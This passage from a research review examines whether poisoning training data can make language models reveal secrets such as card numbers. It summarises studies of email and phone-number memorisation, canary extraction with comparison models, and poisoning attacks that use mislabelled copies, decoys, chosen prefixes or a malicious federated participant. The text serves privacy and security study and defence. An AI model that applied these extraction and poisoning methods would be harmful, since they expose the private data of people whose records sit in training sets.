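Later training can change what a model will produce without giving it new information. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, on factual questions. The training reinforced correct answers that the model had rarely given, until it gave them reliably. This works only if the model already gives the right answer at least occasionally.

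Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, found something similar with personal data and ordinary fine-tuning. They chose email addresses from the Enron archive, checked that GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, did not already produce them, and inserted each one once into Wikipedia text. They then fine-tuned the model on this text and saved a copy after every tenth of the training. They gave each copy 25,000 short prompts taken at random from the web and searched its output for the inserted addresses.

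Some addresses appeared in the output of the first copy of the model saved after it had trained on them. Others appeared only in the output of later copies, although the model had not seen them again. Borkar and colleagues call this second case assisted memorisation, and it accounted for up to a third of the memorisation in their experiments. They also saw it in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2B.

Whether an address surfaced depended partly on which data came next, not just on how long training continued. The researchers took four addresses that had surfaced late and repeated the intervening training seven times for each, with fresh data. On average, an address became extractable in only 35.7 per cent of the repeats. For 177 addresses that had surfaced late, they then removed any intervening text that contained the names in those addresses, and retrained. All but 10 of the 177 stopped appearing.

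Including more addresses from the start had a similar effect. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned ten models on shares of the addresses ranging from 10 to 100 per cent. The model trained on all the addresses revealed up to about 7.5 times as many from the first tenth as the model trained on that tenth alone.

These experiments involved no attacker, but someone who can add training data could try to produce the same effect deliberately. It is less clear how well this would work on card numbers. Text containing the name "John McCarthy" could help a model recall john.mccarthy@gmail.com, but it could also help the model guess an address it had never seen. Guessing is not a concern with card numbers, but an attacker who doesn't know the account digits can only write text that overlaps with the issuer digits and the words around the number.

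### Three things poisoning could change

Poisoning could affect the last three of the four conditions, by changing how strongly the model stores the secret, how well the secret stands out from the alternatives, or how readily the model repeats it. An invented example shows how these effects differ. Suppose that after some prompt, the model gives the true card number a probability of 2 in a million and each of 500 wrong numbers a probability of 3 in a million.

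| Effect of the poison | True number (per million) | Each wrong number (per million) | Rank of the true number | Average samples per appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 501 | 500,000 |
| Model stores the secret more strongly | 50 | 3 | 1 | 20,000 |
| Wrong numbers become less likely | 2 | 1 | 1 | 500,000 |
| Model writes card numbers 50 times as often | 100 | 150 | 501 | 10,000 |

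Any attacker benefits if poisoning makes the model store the secret more strongly. But if poisoning only makes the wrong numbers less likely, the model still hardly ever writes the true number, so an attacker must be able to see or estimate the model's probabilities to benefit.

Making the model write card numbers more often, for instance in response to a trained trigger, brings out the true number sooner than either of the other changes does. But it also makes wrong numbers more frequent by the same factor, so the attacker is no better at telling which one is real. If the model never stored the secret, the attacker just gets more invented numbers.

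## How often models reproduce personal data without poisoning

Language models reproduce some personal data even when nobody has poisoned their training data. Published rates range from less than one in 10,000 to about one in five, partly because researchers use different denominators. Makhlouf and colleagues prompted GPT-J-6B with 5,000 blank headers, and it produced 374 real email addresses. That is 7.5 per 100 prompts and 7.5 per cent of the address-like strings it wrote, but only 0.4 per cent of the addresses that the researchers could verify in its training data. An attacker deciding how many queries to make needs the rate per prompt, and one deciding whether to trust an address needs the rate per output. For somebody whose address was in the training data, the rate per training example matters most.

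### Early demonstrations

Carlini and colleagues added one sentence containing a nine-digit US social security number to five megabytes of financial news, then trained a model with about 600,000 parameters on this text. When they prompted the model with the sentence and the first two to four digits of the number, it completed the number. A random guess at the seven digits missing from the shortest prompt would have had one chance in ten million of being right. Excessive training cannot explain this result, because they stopped training when the model predicted new text best. The model was also much smaller than its training text, so it could not have stored all of that text.

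"The Secret Sharer" describes extracting credit card numbers from a model trained on the Enron emails, using the model's output probabilities to guide the search. Google applied the paper's canary test to Smart Compose, which completes sentences as people write emails and was trained on millions of users' messages.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, extracted hundreds of training passages word for word from GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained and released. *Beyond Disclosure* notes that these passages included personal contact details. The following year, *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* found that models reproduce more of their training text if they are larger, if the text occurs more often in the data, or if the prompt contains more of the original. According to Luo and colleagues, Lukas and colleagues (2023)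 found in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* that leaks of personal data also increase with repetition and model size.

### Contact details in models trained on web text

*Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) reports the highest of the recent rates. The researchers searched the Pile, a public dataset of 383 billion tokens, for email addresses, North American phone numbers and IP addresses, which identify computers on the internet. Automatic searches like this make many mistakes, such as taking the programming constant 2147483647 for a Dallas phone number, so the researchers checked a sample by hand and kept 483 genuine items. They then gave models from the Pythia family, which had trained on the Pile, up to 80 tokens of the text before each item. They counted how often a model reproduced the whole item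 exactly when it always chose the most likely next token.

The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model reproduced 13.6 per cent of the items of personal data. It reproduced 19.6 per cent of the email addresses, 14.2 per cent of the IP addresses, and 3 to 5 per cent of the phone numbers, depending on whether the number included the +1 country code. The phone figures are based on only 6 successes among 142 numbers, so the true rate could easily be half or double that. The test also did not control for cues in the prompt, and some of the successes may have been guesses.

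Luo and colleagues found rates about 18 times lower for both email addresses and phone numbers. They tested mGPT, a family of multilingual models, on the contact details of about 49,000 people in 32 languages, prompting the models with the 100 tokens that preceded each detail. The 13-billion-parameter model reproduced 527 email addresses (1.08 per cent) and 118 phone numbers (0.23 per cent).

Most of these successes disappear under the cue-resistant test. When the model got a phone number right, the prompt had revealed 85 per cent of it on average, compared with 18 per cent when the model got it wrong. French numbers made up 59 of the 118 successes, because the French data contained many near-duplicates. When prompts revealed less than half of the target, the success rate was close to zero for both kinds of data.

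The study gives too little attention to the few exceptions. The only English phone number that the largest model reproduced had an overlap of 0.20 with its prompt, and the only Swedish one had an overlap of 0.33. Unless the prompts contained cues that the overlap score doesn't measure, the model had probably memorised both numbers. Two in roughly 50,000 is a tiny rate, but each would still be a real leak of someone's phone number.

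Prompts built from names elicited correct contact details much less often than prompts using the original text. Luo and colleagues tried six prompts per person, three with the name alone and three that added the person's other contact detail. The largest model produced 172 correct email addresses in about 290,000 prompts, or 0.06 per cent, and 143 of them were Gmail addresses. When they used English prompts for every language, the rate rose to 0.11 per cent, again mainly because of Gmail addresses. The rate for phone numbers stayed below 0.01 per cent.

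When the researchers asked for lists of contact details without naming anyone, the largest model produced 140 real email addresses (0.29 per cent of the addresses it wrote) and 2,074 real phone numbers (0.28 per cent of the numbers it wrote). Some of these matches were probably due to chance. The phone numbers came from 640,000 outputs, so an attacker would have needed about 300 outputs for each real number.

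### Repetition

Makhlouf and colleagues give the clearest picture of how repetition affects real personal data. They counted how often each Enron address and phone number occurred in the Pile, then checked whether it appeared anywhere in 315,000 outputs from seven models:

| Occurrences in the training data | Email addresses recovered | Phone numbers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 1,806 (0.2%) | 8 of 564 (1.4%) |
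| 2–3 | 76 of 23,173 (0.3%) | 135 of 8,566 (1.6%) |
| 4–5 | 49 of 15,864 (0.3%) | 64 of 4,323 (1.5%) |
| 6–13 | 189 of 28,192 (0.7%) | 245 of 8,238 (3.0%) |
| 14–49 (emails), 14–45 (phones) | 335 of 13,232 (2.5%) | 264 of 4,146 (6.4%) |
| 50 or more (emails), 46 or more (phones) | 1,191 of 4,422 (26.9%) | 375 of 1,425 (26.3%) |

The table pools 63 runs with different models and prompts, so any single run would recover much less. For email addresses, the recovery rate changes little up to 13 occurrences and then climbs steeply. The 20 per cent of addresses that occurred at least 14 times account for 83 per cent of those recovered. An address in an email signature can easily occur that often, because it appears in every message the person sends and in quoted replies.

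Some of the recoveries in the top rows may be guesses, such as email addresses that follow a common name pattern. Phone numbers within a company often share their first six digits, and a model that has learned those digits has only 10,000 possible endings to guess from. If guesses account for many of the recoveries in those rows, repetition increases memorisation even more steeply than the table shows.

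The number of repetitions that makes a secret extractable depends partly on how the model is trained. Carlini and colleagues trained two copies of a language model with different settings and got nearly identical accuracy, but one memorised a canary (a made-up secret planted in the training data) far more strongly than the other. They could extract the canary from the model that memorised it more strongly if it occurred nine times in the data.

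### Model size and prompt length

Makhlouf and colleagues compared four Pythia models that differ only in size. When prompted with blank email headers, the model with 70 million parameters produced 1 distinct real address per run, while those with 160 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion produced 6, 88 and 263. The number of addresses grew about fortyfold between 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, a ninefold increase in size. The proportion of address-like strings that were real also rose with size, from 0.3 per cent for the smallest model to 4.1 per cent for the largest Pythia model.

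The trend with model size is less regular in the tests by Subramani and colleagues. Their smallest model, with 160 million parameters, reproduced 2.7 per cent of all items. The rate for email addresses rose with size up to 2.8 billion parameters, but was no higher at 6.9 billion. Phone numbers showed no clear trend, though the models reproduced so few that a moderate trend would have been hard to see. Halfway through pretraining, the 6.9-billion-parameter model already reproduced items at about the same rate as it did at the end.

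Longer prompts usually help a model reproduce personal data, but how much they help depends on the data. Subramani and colleagues varied the prompt from 10 to 80 tokens. To score similarity, they divided the number of character changes needed to correct the output by the length of the target, then subtracted the result from one. With only ten tokens, the largest model still had an average similarity of 0.34. An output can score above zero without leaking anything, because any output ending in ".com" partly matches many email addresses, so 0.34 is not the share of items leaked.

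In experiments by Makhlouf and colleagues, prompting GPT-J-6B with real training text helped surprisingly little in extracting email addresses. The model produced 413 real addresses per run when prompted with the first twelve words of real emails, compared with 374 from blank headers. Real text made a larger difference for phone numbers, raising the count from 76 to 180. Phone numbers probably come later in an email than addresses do, in text that a blank header gives the model little help in producing.

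### Fine-tuned models and names

*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) examines fine-tuning on private data, the more likely source of card numbers, but it tests for people's names instead. The researchers fine-tuned seven models on 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries to write follow-up plans for patients. The names appeared in the summaries but not in the plans the models had to produce. Before and after fine-tuning, the researchers prompted the models with the text preceding each name and counted correct completions.

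| Model | Correct names before fine-tuning | After | Before, with the first letter given | After, with the first letter given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 | 1 | 25 | 91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13 | 8 | 83 | 48 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 51 | 40 | 90 | 70 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 3 | 7 | 15 | 47 |

The hospital records were private, so the models had presumably never seen them before fine-tuning. Yet the table shows that Gemma 3 12B got 51 names right at that stage. It must have guessed them, perhaps because the names were common or the prompt contained clues. Its 40 correct names after fine-tuning are therefore not evidence of 40 memorised secrets. The small Llama model went from 25 correct names to 91, which is good evidence that it learned something about the names in the records.

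Szep and colleagues also dispute the usual view that models are more likely to reproduce data that is repeated more often. In their fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B model, how often a name occurred in the records explained less than 24 per cent of the variation in how often the model produced it. They call frequency a poor predictor, but this figure corresponds to a correlation of about 0.49, which is moderate. They also counted a name as extracted if it matched any name in the records, even if it was wrong for that prompt, so their count includes guesses at common names as well as memorised names.

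Memorisation seems to depend on whether data is relevant to the model's task, not only on how often it appears. Names in document headers were among the most frequent in the records but irrelevant to the task, and the model memorised them only when the researchers raised the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, about tenfold. A number copied into every document may therefore leak less often than its frequency suggests if the model doesn't need it for the task. In these tests, extraction success rose sharply as the prompt grew from 25 to 50 tokens and only slightly beyond that.

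### Models that do not write from left to right

Nearly all the models tested so far generate one token at a time. A diffusion language model instead starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, in any order. If it fills two blanks in the same step, it chooses each token independently of the other, so it is less likely to reproduce a long string exactly. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* that dividing the same sequence of choices into smaller steps cannot lower the chance of exact recovery, provided that correct context never makes the remaining tokens harder to recover.

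One study trained a diffusion model and an ordinary model, each with 1.1 billion parameters, on the same data. It then fine-tuned both on the Enron emails, along with LLaDA-8B, a larger diffusion model. Each model was given the 100 tokens before each of 3,000 email addresses and 3,000 phone numbers. An item counted as extractable if it had at least a 50 per cent chance of appearing in 10,000 samples, which requires a probability of only about one in 14,400 per sample.

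By this standard, the ordinary model could be made to reveal 213 addresses (7.1 per cent) and 5 phone numbers (0.2 per cent). The matching diffusion model revealed 16 addresses and no phone numbers, even when it filled in one token per step. LLaDA-8B revealed 179 addresses and 23 phone numbers with one token per step, but only 9 addresses and 7 phone numbers when it filled every blank at once.

Luo, Yu and colleagues suggest that diffusion training makes long unbroken passages harder to memorise because it hides random tokens throughout the text. Their test may also extract more memorised text from ordinary models because it asks them to continue a prefix, which is what they are trained to do. The LLaDA-8B result shows that a diffusion design does not guarantee privacy, although that model was trained on about 150 times as much text as the smaller ones.

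### Google's reports on its own models

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) found no personal information in the memorised outputs of any Gemma 3 model, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. The developers sampled passages from across the training data, prompted the models with 50 tokens of each, and checked whether the models reproduced the next 50. They counted an output as memorised if it matched the original exactly or with up to 10 per cent of the text changed, and ran a detector for personal information over these outputs. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports the same finding for the Gemini 2 family.

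The detector flags anything that might be personal and raises many false alarms, so a result of zero is more convincing. Google also filtered some personal information out of the training data. But the rate is a share of memorised outputs, not of people whose details were in the training data. A model could reproduce a phone number correctly and still not be counted if it got the rest of the 50 tokens wrong.

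A random sample of training text also contains very little personal data. Subramani and colleagues estimate from the hand-checked sample that the whole Pile contains about 12.6 million email addresses and 307,000 phone numbers, or roughly one address per 30,000 tokens and one phone number per 1.2 million. If Google's data were similar, a million random 50-token continuations would contain about 1,600 email addresses but only 40 phone numbers. Even at the rate Subramani and colleagues found for Pythia-6.9B, a model would reproduce only one or two of the 40. Finding none would therefore be weak evidence that models don't reproduce phone numbers, and even weaker evidence for card numbers, which are presumably rarer in web text.

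Google's figures suggest that model size affects memorisation less than it did in the Pythia experiments. The Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters had nearly the same memorisation rates, all much lower than those of earlier Gemma models. *VaultGemma* (2025) attributes this decline to changes in the models' design and training. VaultGemma itself is a Gemma model trained with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the model. Google tested it on about a million training passages and detected no memorisation.

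### Why the rates differ so much

The experiments that prompted models with genuine preceding text are the easiest to compare:

| Study | Model | Outputs allowed per item | Email addresses | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subramani and colleagues | Pythia-6.9B | 1 | 19.6% | 4.2% |
| Luo and colleagues | mGPT-13B | 1 | 1.08% | 0.23% |
| Luo and colleagues | GPT-J-6B | 1 | 0.95% | – |
| Luo, Yu and colleagues | Ordinary model, 1.1B | 10,000 | 7.1% | 0.2% |
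| Luo, Yu and colleagues | Diffusion model, 1.1B | 10,000 | 0.5% | 0% |

The ordinary model with 1.1 billion parameters reproduced email addresses at a much higher rate than mGPT-13B, despite being far smaller. It had up to 10,000 attempts at each item instead of one, and it had just finished fine-tuning on the emails that contained the addresses. Its rate is a better guide to what an attacker could get from a fine-tuned model over many attempts, but a poor guide to what a single query would reveal.

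The gap between the two highest-profile results, 19.6 and 1.08 per cent, is probably largely due to how the researchers chose the addresses. Subramani and colleagues sampled from a list of detections, so an address that occurred a thousand times in the Pile was presumably a thousand times as likely to enter the sample as one that occurred once. In the Enron data that Makhlouf and colleagues studied, the 5 per cent of addresses that occur at least 50 times account for at least 16 per cent of all occurrences. A sample of occurrences therefore overrepresents frequent addresses, which models memorise best. It fairly estimates the risk for a random mention of an address but overstates the risk for a random person.

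Luo and colleagues selected passages that contained an email address and a phone number and could be matched to one person's name. They used a different training set with text in dozens of languages. They also let the model write only 15 tokens, which could cut off a long address. Any of these choices could have lowered their rate.

Luo and colleagues found that GPT-J-6B reproduced 0.95 per cent of Enron addresses when given the preceding text. Makhlouf and colleagues got 374 real addresses from the same model, which sounds more alarming but is an even smaller share of the total. When an archive contains tens of thousands of addresses, a model can expose hundreds of people while reproducing less than 1 per cent of them.

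The two groups also count different things as leaks. Makhlouf and colleagues include real addresses that the model may have guessed, because they want to measure exposure, while Luo and colleagues discount these to measure memorisation. A poisoning experiment therefore needs its own unpoisoned control, because using a rate from another study could make a poison look highly effective or useless.

### Card numbers

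Carlini and colleagues' experiment on the Enron emails shows that an unpoisoned model can leak card numbers from ordinary correspondence. It used a small model, of a kind developers no longer use for chatbots, and an attack that required access to the model's probabilities. The 2026 studies above measured email addresses, phone numbers, IP addresses and names, but not card numbers, so they do not show how often current models reproduce card numbers.

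Phone numbers are the closest substitute for card numbers, but how often models reproduce them probably overstates the risk for a card number that occurs equally often, because much of a phone number is predictable. Subramani and colleagues found that models were about five times as likely to reproduce the area code as the whole number. A card's issuer digits are also predictable, but its account digits are not.

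How often a card number is repeated could raise or lower the risk. Most people do not put a card number in their email signature, so it is unlikely to reach the 46 or more occurrences at which Makhlouf and colleagues recovered a quarter of phone numbers. But if a customer emails a card number to a travel agency and the two exchange eight more messages that quote the original, the number occurs nine times. Carlini and colleagues could extract a canary from one of their two models after that many repetitions.

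Experiments with planted numbers offer a more direct baseline, though a synthetic secret in a fixed sentence may be easier or harder to memorise than a real one in a messy email. Without poison, Panda and colleagues extracted none of their twelve-digit numbers, but they counted only complete numbers as successes. In Tramèr and colleagues' experiment, the median six-digit secret ranked 9,018th among a million candidates without poison. The model had therefore stored part of the number, but an attacker would still have had to try thousands of wrong ones first.

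## Poisoning that makes the true number stand out from the alternatives

Poison can make a partly stored secret easier to find by changing how the model treats the wrong numbers. Tramèr and colleagues lower the model's confidence in every possible value, so that the one in the training data is easier to pick out. Their attacker must see the model's probabilities. Al Mamun and colleagues try to make the wrong values so unlikely that the model writes the true one itself, in which case the attacker needs only its output.

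### Why copying the target does not help

Tramèr and colleagues set out the problem as a game between a challenger, who trains a model, and an adversary. For card numbers, it would run as follows:

1. The challenger gathers a training set and picks one secret at random from a list of possible values, such as all the valid numbers under one issuer number.
2. The adversary, who knows the list but not which value the challenger picked, supplies some poisoned text.
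3. The challenger trains a model on the training set, the secret and the poison together.
4. The adversary queries the finished model and names a value, and wins if it is the secret.

The list represents what the attacker knows beforehand. If its only two entries are "this record was in the training data" and "it was not", the game is membership inference, which means working out whether a model trained on a known record. The game becomes extraction when the list holds every possible card number. An attacker is very unlikely to guess a long number correctly at the first attempt, so in extraction the attacker ranks all the values, and the score is the exposure of the true one. The game assumes that exactly one value on the list was in the training data.

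Adding many copies of the target to make the model memorise it strongly hurts the attacker in the membership game. The model learns the record from the attacker's copies, so it appears to have memorised the record whether or not the victim's own copy was there. In the extraction game, the attacker doesn't know the number and could only plant guesses. If the model later ranked a planted guess as the most likely number, the attacker would have learned only that the model remembered the poison.

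The attacker instead needs the model to behave as differently as possible depending on whether the secret was in the training data. Tramèr and colleagues show that poisoning can achieve this, and can do so perfectly with a nearest-neighbour classifier, a simple program that labels an item by finding the k most similar items in its training data and taking a majority vote. Suppose k is five and the attacker wants to know whether a particular picture of a ship was in the training data. The attacker adds four copies of the picture, two labelled "ship" and two labelled "frog", and a nearly identical picture labelled "frog".

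If the victim's picture was not in the data, the five nearest items are all the attacker's, and "frog" wins by three to two. If it was, the five nearest items are all exact copies, the nearly identical one is no longer among them, and "ship" wins by three to two. A single query therefore reveals whether the victim's picture was in the data. Without poison, some items have no effect on such a classifier's answers, so nobody could detect their presence.

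Neural networks do not take votes, so Tramèr and colleagues looked for poison with a similar effect. Earlier work had found that outliers, examples that fit badly with the rest of the data, are the easiest to identify as training data, because a model predicts them poorly unless it has trained on them. An attacker can't alter the victim's record, but can add data that makes it look like an outlier. Tramèr and colleagues did this to an image classifier by adding copies of the target picture with a wrong label. For one picture of a ship, the unpoisoned model's confidence in the right label was 99.99 to 100 per cent if it had trained on the picture and 99.98 to 100 per cent if it had not, too close to tell apart. With 16 mislabelled copies added, its confidence was 0.4 to 28.5 per cent if it had also trained on the correctly labelled picture and 0 to 2.4 per cent if it had not. The model was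 much worse at recognising the picture in both cases, but any confidence above 2.4 per cent now showed that the correctly labelled picture was in the training data.

They tested 250 pictures and allowed the attacker to wrongly flag one in a thousand of the pictures that were not in the training data. Adding eight mislabelled copies of each picture raised the share of training pictures that the attacker detected from 7 to 59 per cent. Detection improved most for the pictures that had been hardest to detect, rising from 0.1 to 43 per cent with four copies. A record that resembles thousands of others is fairly safe from an ordinary attack, but apparently not from an attacker who can also poison the training data.

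The poisoned copies all needed the same wrong label. When each copy had a different wrong label, the attack did worse at low false-alarm rates than it had without poison. The model spread its confidence over all the labels, and adding one correctly labelled example had little effect on that confidence.

### Comparison models

A language model can assign a higher probability to common numbers than to a secret, just as a popular date of birth can score higher than the true one. Tramèr and colleagues found that their unpoisoned models gave numbers such as 000000 and 123456 a lower loss than the planted secrets. The secrets had an average exposure of 3.1 bits, slightly less than the information in one digit.

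The remedy is to train comparison models, which researchers also call shadow or reference models, on similar text that does not include the secret. The attacker then scores each candidate c after the prefix x by

score(c) = log P(c | x) − average of log P′(c | x)

where P is the probability from the model under attack and P′ the probability from each comparison model. Suppose that the attacked model gives 123456 a probability of 1,000 in a million and the secret, 418463, only 4 in a million. If the comparison models also give 123456 a probability of 1,000 in a million, its score is zero. If they give 418463 only 1 in a million, the attacked model finds it four times as likely as they do, and it moves ahead.

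Without any poison, using two comparison models raised the average exposure from 3.1 to 7.1 bits. Adding more models raised it only to 7.4. The share of secrets that an attacker could find within 100 guesses rose from 0.1 to 10 per cent, also without poison.

Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *TRAP* that most measures of memorisation make some comparison of this kind, and that the choice of reference decides what counts as memorised. If the reference is a general language model, everything the attacked model learned from a company's emails counts, including the issuer digits of the company's usual bank. They prefer a reference trained on a different half of the same data. It will have learned the issuer digits too, so the comparison cancels them out and leaves only what is particular to one record. An attacker will rarely have the other half of a company's emails and must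 use similar text instead.

Even with comparison models, an attacker cannot recover every stored passage. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 comparison models with up to a billion parameters. When a model was trained only once on a normal amount of data, the attack ranked a random training passage above a random new one less than 70 per cent of the time. Of the 1,000 passages the attack rated most likely to be training data, 713 were, but none of these was practical to extract. Even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of success.

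If a number is short, an attacker can list every possible value and run the test on each. But the test still has to be accurate, and *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) concluded that one of the leading comparison-model attacks loses much of its advantage when developers take ordinary precautions against overfitting.

### Six-digit secrets in small language models

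For the language-model experiment, Tramèr and colleagues trained small versions of GPT-2 on WikiText-2, about three million tokens of Wikipedia text. They inserted canaries, each made of a 125-token prefix and a random six-digit number. They paired 45 prefixes with 45 numbers across 45 models and averaged over the 2,025 combinations, so that no unusually easy number or prefix would distort the result. The attacker gave each model the prefix followed by each of the million possible numbers, and ranked the numbers by the corrected score.

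A sentence has no label to falsify, so the poison instead repeated the prefix with a wrong continuation. A model trained on this gives the wrong continuation a high probability and every six-digit value a very low one. The true value's probability also falls, but by less than the others, because the true value appeared once in that position in the training data. In the invented example, the secret's probability might fall from 4 in a million to 0.2 in a million, while a comparison model trained on the same poison gives it 0.01 in a million. The attacked model is now 20 times less likely to write the secret, but the probability it gives the secret is 20 times the comparison model's, up from 4 times without the poison.

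With 64 poisoned passages, or 0.3 per cent of the training data, average exposure rose from 7.4 to 9.2 bits. As with the pictures, consistency mattered. Repeating one random continuation raised exposure, but by less than the researchers' best choice. Using a different random one each time reduced exposure to below its unpoisoned level.

Tramèr and colleagues also considered an attacker who can choose the text before the secret. The attacker might write the form that customers fill in. If the developer joins each user's text into one long document, the attacker might instead send the victim a message just before the victim types the secret. Secrets were more exposed when they followed text in which the model had trouble predicting the next token, such as computer code or a random string of tokens. Prefixes in Chinese, Russian and other languages with non-Latin scripts did not help the attacker.

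An attacker who both chose such a prefix and added 64 poisoned passages reached 11.4 bits:

| Attacker's methods | Average exposure (bits) | Equivalent rank among a million |
|---|---|---|
| Neither poison nor comparison models | 3.1 | 117,000 |
| Poison only | 7.3 | 6,300 |
| Comparison models only | 7.4 | 5,900 |
| Comparison models, and poison with a fixed prefix | 9.2 | 1,700 |
| Comparison models, and poison with a chosen prefix | 11.4 | 370 |

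The fall in the median number of guesses from 9,018 to 230 compares the third row of the table with the last. (These medians differ from the ranks in the table, which are calculated from average exposure.) This well-known 39-fold improvement applies to an attacker who also controls the text before the secret. An attacker who can only add text elsewhere in the training data gains 1.8 bits, which means about 3.5 times fewer guesses. This much weaker attack is usually the relevant one for card numbers in other people's emails.

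Some of the gains came from secrets that poisoning brought within an attacker's reach. In just 100 guesses, the chance of success rose from 10 per cent to about 42 per cent with both methods of poisoning. The table also shows that poison can replace comparison models, since each raised exposure by a little over 4 bits when used alone. For a very large language model, training even one comparison model may cost more than an attacker can afford, while getting a few dozen passages into the training data may be fairly cheap.

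### What partial knowledge of the prefix costs

The main results assume that the attacker knows all 125 tokens before the secret, or about 500 characters. Tramèr and colleagues repeated the attack with only the last few tokens, using the same shortened text in the poison and the queries. Exposure rose steadily with the number of tokens known. The poisoned attack outperformed the unpoisoned one only if the attacker knew at least eight or so tokens (about six English words).

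The invented sentence "Please put the hotel on my card," is probably about eight tokens long, so an attacker who knew every word would be near the point where poisoning starts to help. An attacker who guessed only "on my card," would have too few tokens to reach it. Those words also come before many other numbers, so poison that used them would compete with all the other text containing them.

A standard form is riskier than a casual email in this respect because an attacker can more easily learn its wording. If thousands of customers fill in the same booking template, the attacker can fill it in too, and then needs to find out only the part that identifies a particular customer.

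### From six digits to twelve

Tramèr and colleagues chose six digits so that they could rank every value. An attacker who could score 1,000 candidates a second would need 17 minutes for the million six-digit values, just under three hours for the 10 million valid numbers under a known eight-digit issuer number, and 32 years for the trillion values of twelve unknown digits. The attacker must also score every candidate on each comparison model.

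Estimating a longer canary's rank from a random sample doesn't help an attacker, because the estimate starts from the true number.

An attacker could instead build numbers one digit at a time, extending the most probable partial numbers first, as the search by Carlini and colleagues does. That search relies on each added digit only ever lowering a number's probability. A score corrected with comparison models can rise when a digit is added, so the attacker can't safely discard a partial number that scores poorly after four digits. Good approximate searches may exist, but the six-digit experiment did not need one, so it does not show how well they would work.

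It is also unclear from the six-digit results how much a longer secret would stand out. If a twelve-digit number gained the same 12.1 bits as the median six-digit number did with both methods of poisoning, it would still rank about 230 millionth. If it gained twice as many bits because it is twice as long, it would rank about 53,000th. These problems largely disappear for an attacker with a receipt that leaves only 100,000 valid candidates.

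### Raising the loss on wrong numbers

In June 2026, Al Mamun and colleagues described an attack that makes the model produce the secret, so the attacker doesn't have to rank candidate numbers. In their account, ordinary training on the victim's record lowers the model's loss on the true number. The attacker supplies decoys, which are records of the same form with wrong numbers, and arranges for training to raise the loss on them. If both effects are strong enough, the true number ends up with a much lower loss than nearby alternatives. The model can no longer do moderately well by giving every plausible number a similar probability, and has to learn the true number exactly.

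They measure the depth of the hole with a ratio:

r = loss on the true number / average loss on nearby wrong numbers

If the loss on the true number is 0.5 and the average loss on the wrong numbers is 10, r is 0.05. In their experiments, r for successful attacks clustered between 0.01 and 0.06. They conclude that success depends on this relative gap, not on the absolute loss on the wrong numbers.

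The ratio describes a successful attack well, but it is weaker evidence of what caused the success. If a model gives a nine-digit number a probability of 0.5, the loss on that number is 0.69. The 81 numbers that differ from it in a single digit share at most the remaining 0.5, so their average loss is at least 5.1 and r cannot exceed 0.14. At a probability of 0.92, r cannot exceed 0.012. A model that has thoroughly memorised a number will therefore have a small r, however it came to memorise it. A small r also does not guarantee a leak. With a loss of 5 on the true number and 100 on the others, r is again 0.05, but the model writes the true number less than once in a hundred attempts.

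The picture of a hole surrounded by decoys is also somewhat misleading, because the attacker doesn't know the secret and so can't choose numbers close to it. In the example that Al Mamun and colleagues give, the decoys hold random numbers. Two random nine-digit numbers agree on average in fewer than one position, so a hundred decoys can't surround one value among a billion. If the attack works as intended, the model must be learning from the decoys to assign a low probability to nearly any number in that position except the one in the victim's record. That is quite close to what Tramèr and colleagues were doing. Their plots of the loss surface don't establish whether the decoys surround the true number, because they show how the loss on that number changes when the model's weights change, not when the number's digits change.

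### Control of the loss, the data or one participant

Al Mamun and colleagues tested three kinds of attacker on nine language models, from DistilGPT-2, with 82 million parameters, to Llama 2 13B. Each test targeted 100 made-up secrets at once. They gave each model the text before a secret and computed the probability that it would write the whole secret next. If that probability is above 0.1, ten samples will usually include the secret. If it is above 0.5, greedy decoding must produce the secret, because each of its digits must then have a probability above 0.5.

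| What the attacker controls | Secrets above 0.5 without poison | Secrets above 0.5 with poison |
|---|---|---|
| The training loss and some of the data | 0–1% | 99–100% |
| Some of the data only | 0–1% | 54–100% |
| One of ten participants in federated learning | 0–7% | 83–100% |

An attacker who controls the training loss can change it to make the decoys less likely while treating all other text normally. In GPT-2 Small, this raised the probability of one made-up social security number from 0.07 to 0.92. An attacker with that much access to a company's training program would often have simpler ways to steal its data, so the near-perfect results are mainly useful for showing how the mechanism works.

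An attacker with access only to the data has a harder problem, because ordinary training on a decoy makes the wrong number in it more likely. Al Mamun and colleagues add text to each decoy to counteract this. They choose the text using a surrogate, the attacker's own stand-in for the victim's model, so that normal training on the altered decoy changes the weights roughly as it would if the attacker controlled the loss.

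This need to reverse the effect of training may explain why their decoys can contain many different numbers, even though varied continuations made the attack by Tramèr and colleagues less effective. But the two experiments differ in many other ways, and neither group tested the other's poison.

In the federated experiment, ten participants each held 10,000 records, and one of them was malicious. Its records were all decoys, and it altered its own loss before sending its weight changes to the server. Unlike in the other attacks, the server averaged these changes with those of nine honest participants, and the attack could work only if the participant who held the secret trained on it. Success was still high, but training was very long, with ten passes over the local data in each of 80 rounds. Even without an attack, up to 23 per cent of the secrets had a probability above 0.1.

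### Results when the attacker controls only data

The data-only results vary considerably between models:

| Model | Above 0.1 without poison | Above 0.1 with poison | Above 0.3 with poison | Above 0.5 with poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 (82M) | 2% | 92% | 68% | 54% |
| GPT-2 Small (124M) | 3% | 94% | 74% | 57% |
| GPT-Neo (125M) | 2% | 95% | 76% | 60% |
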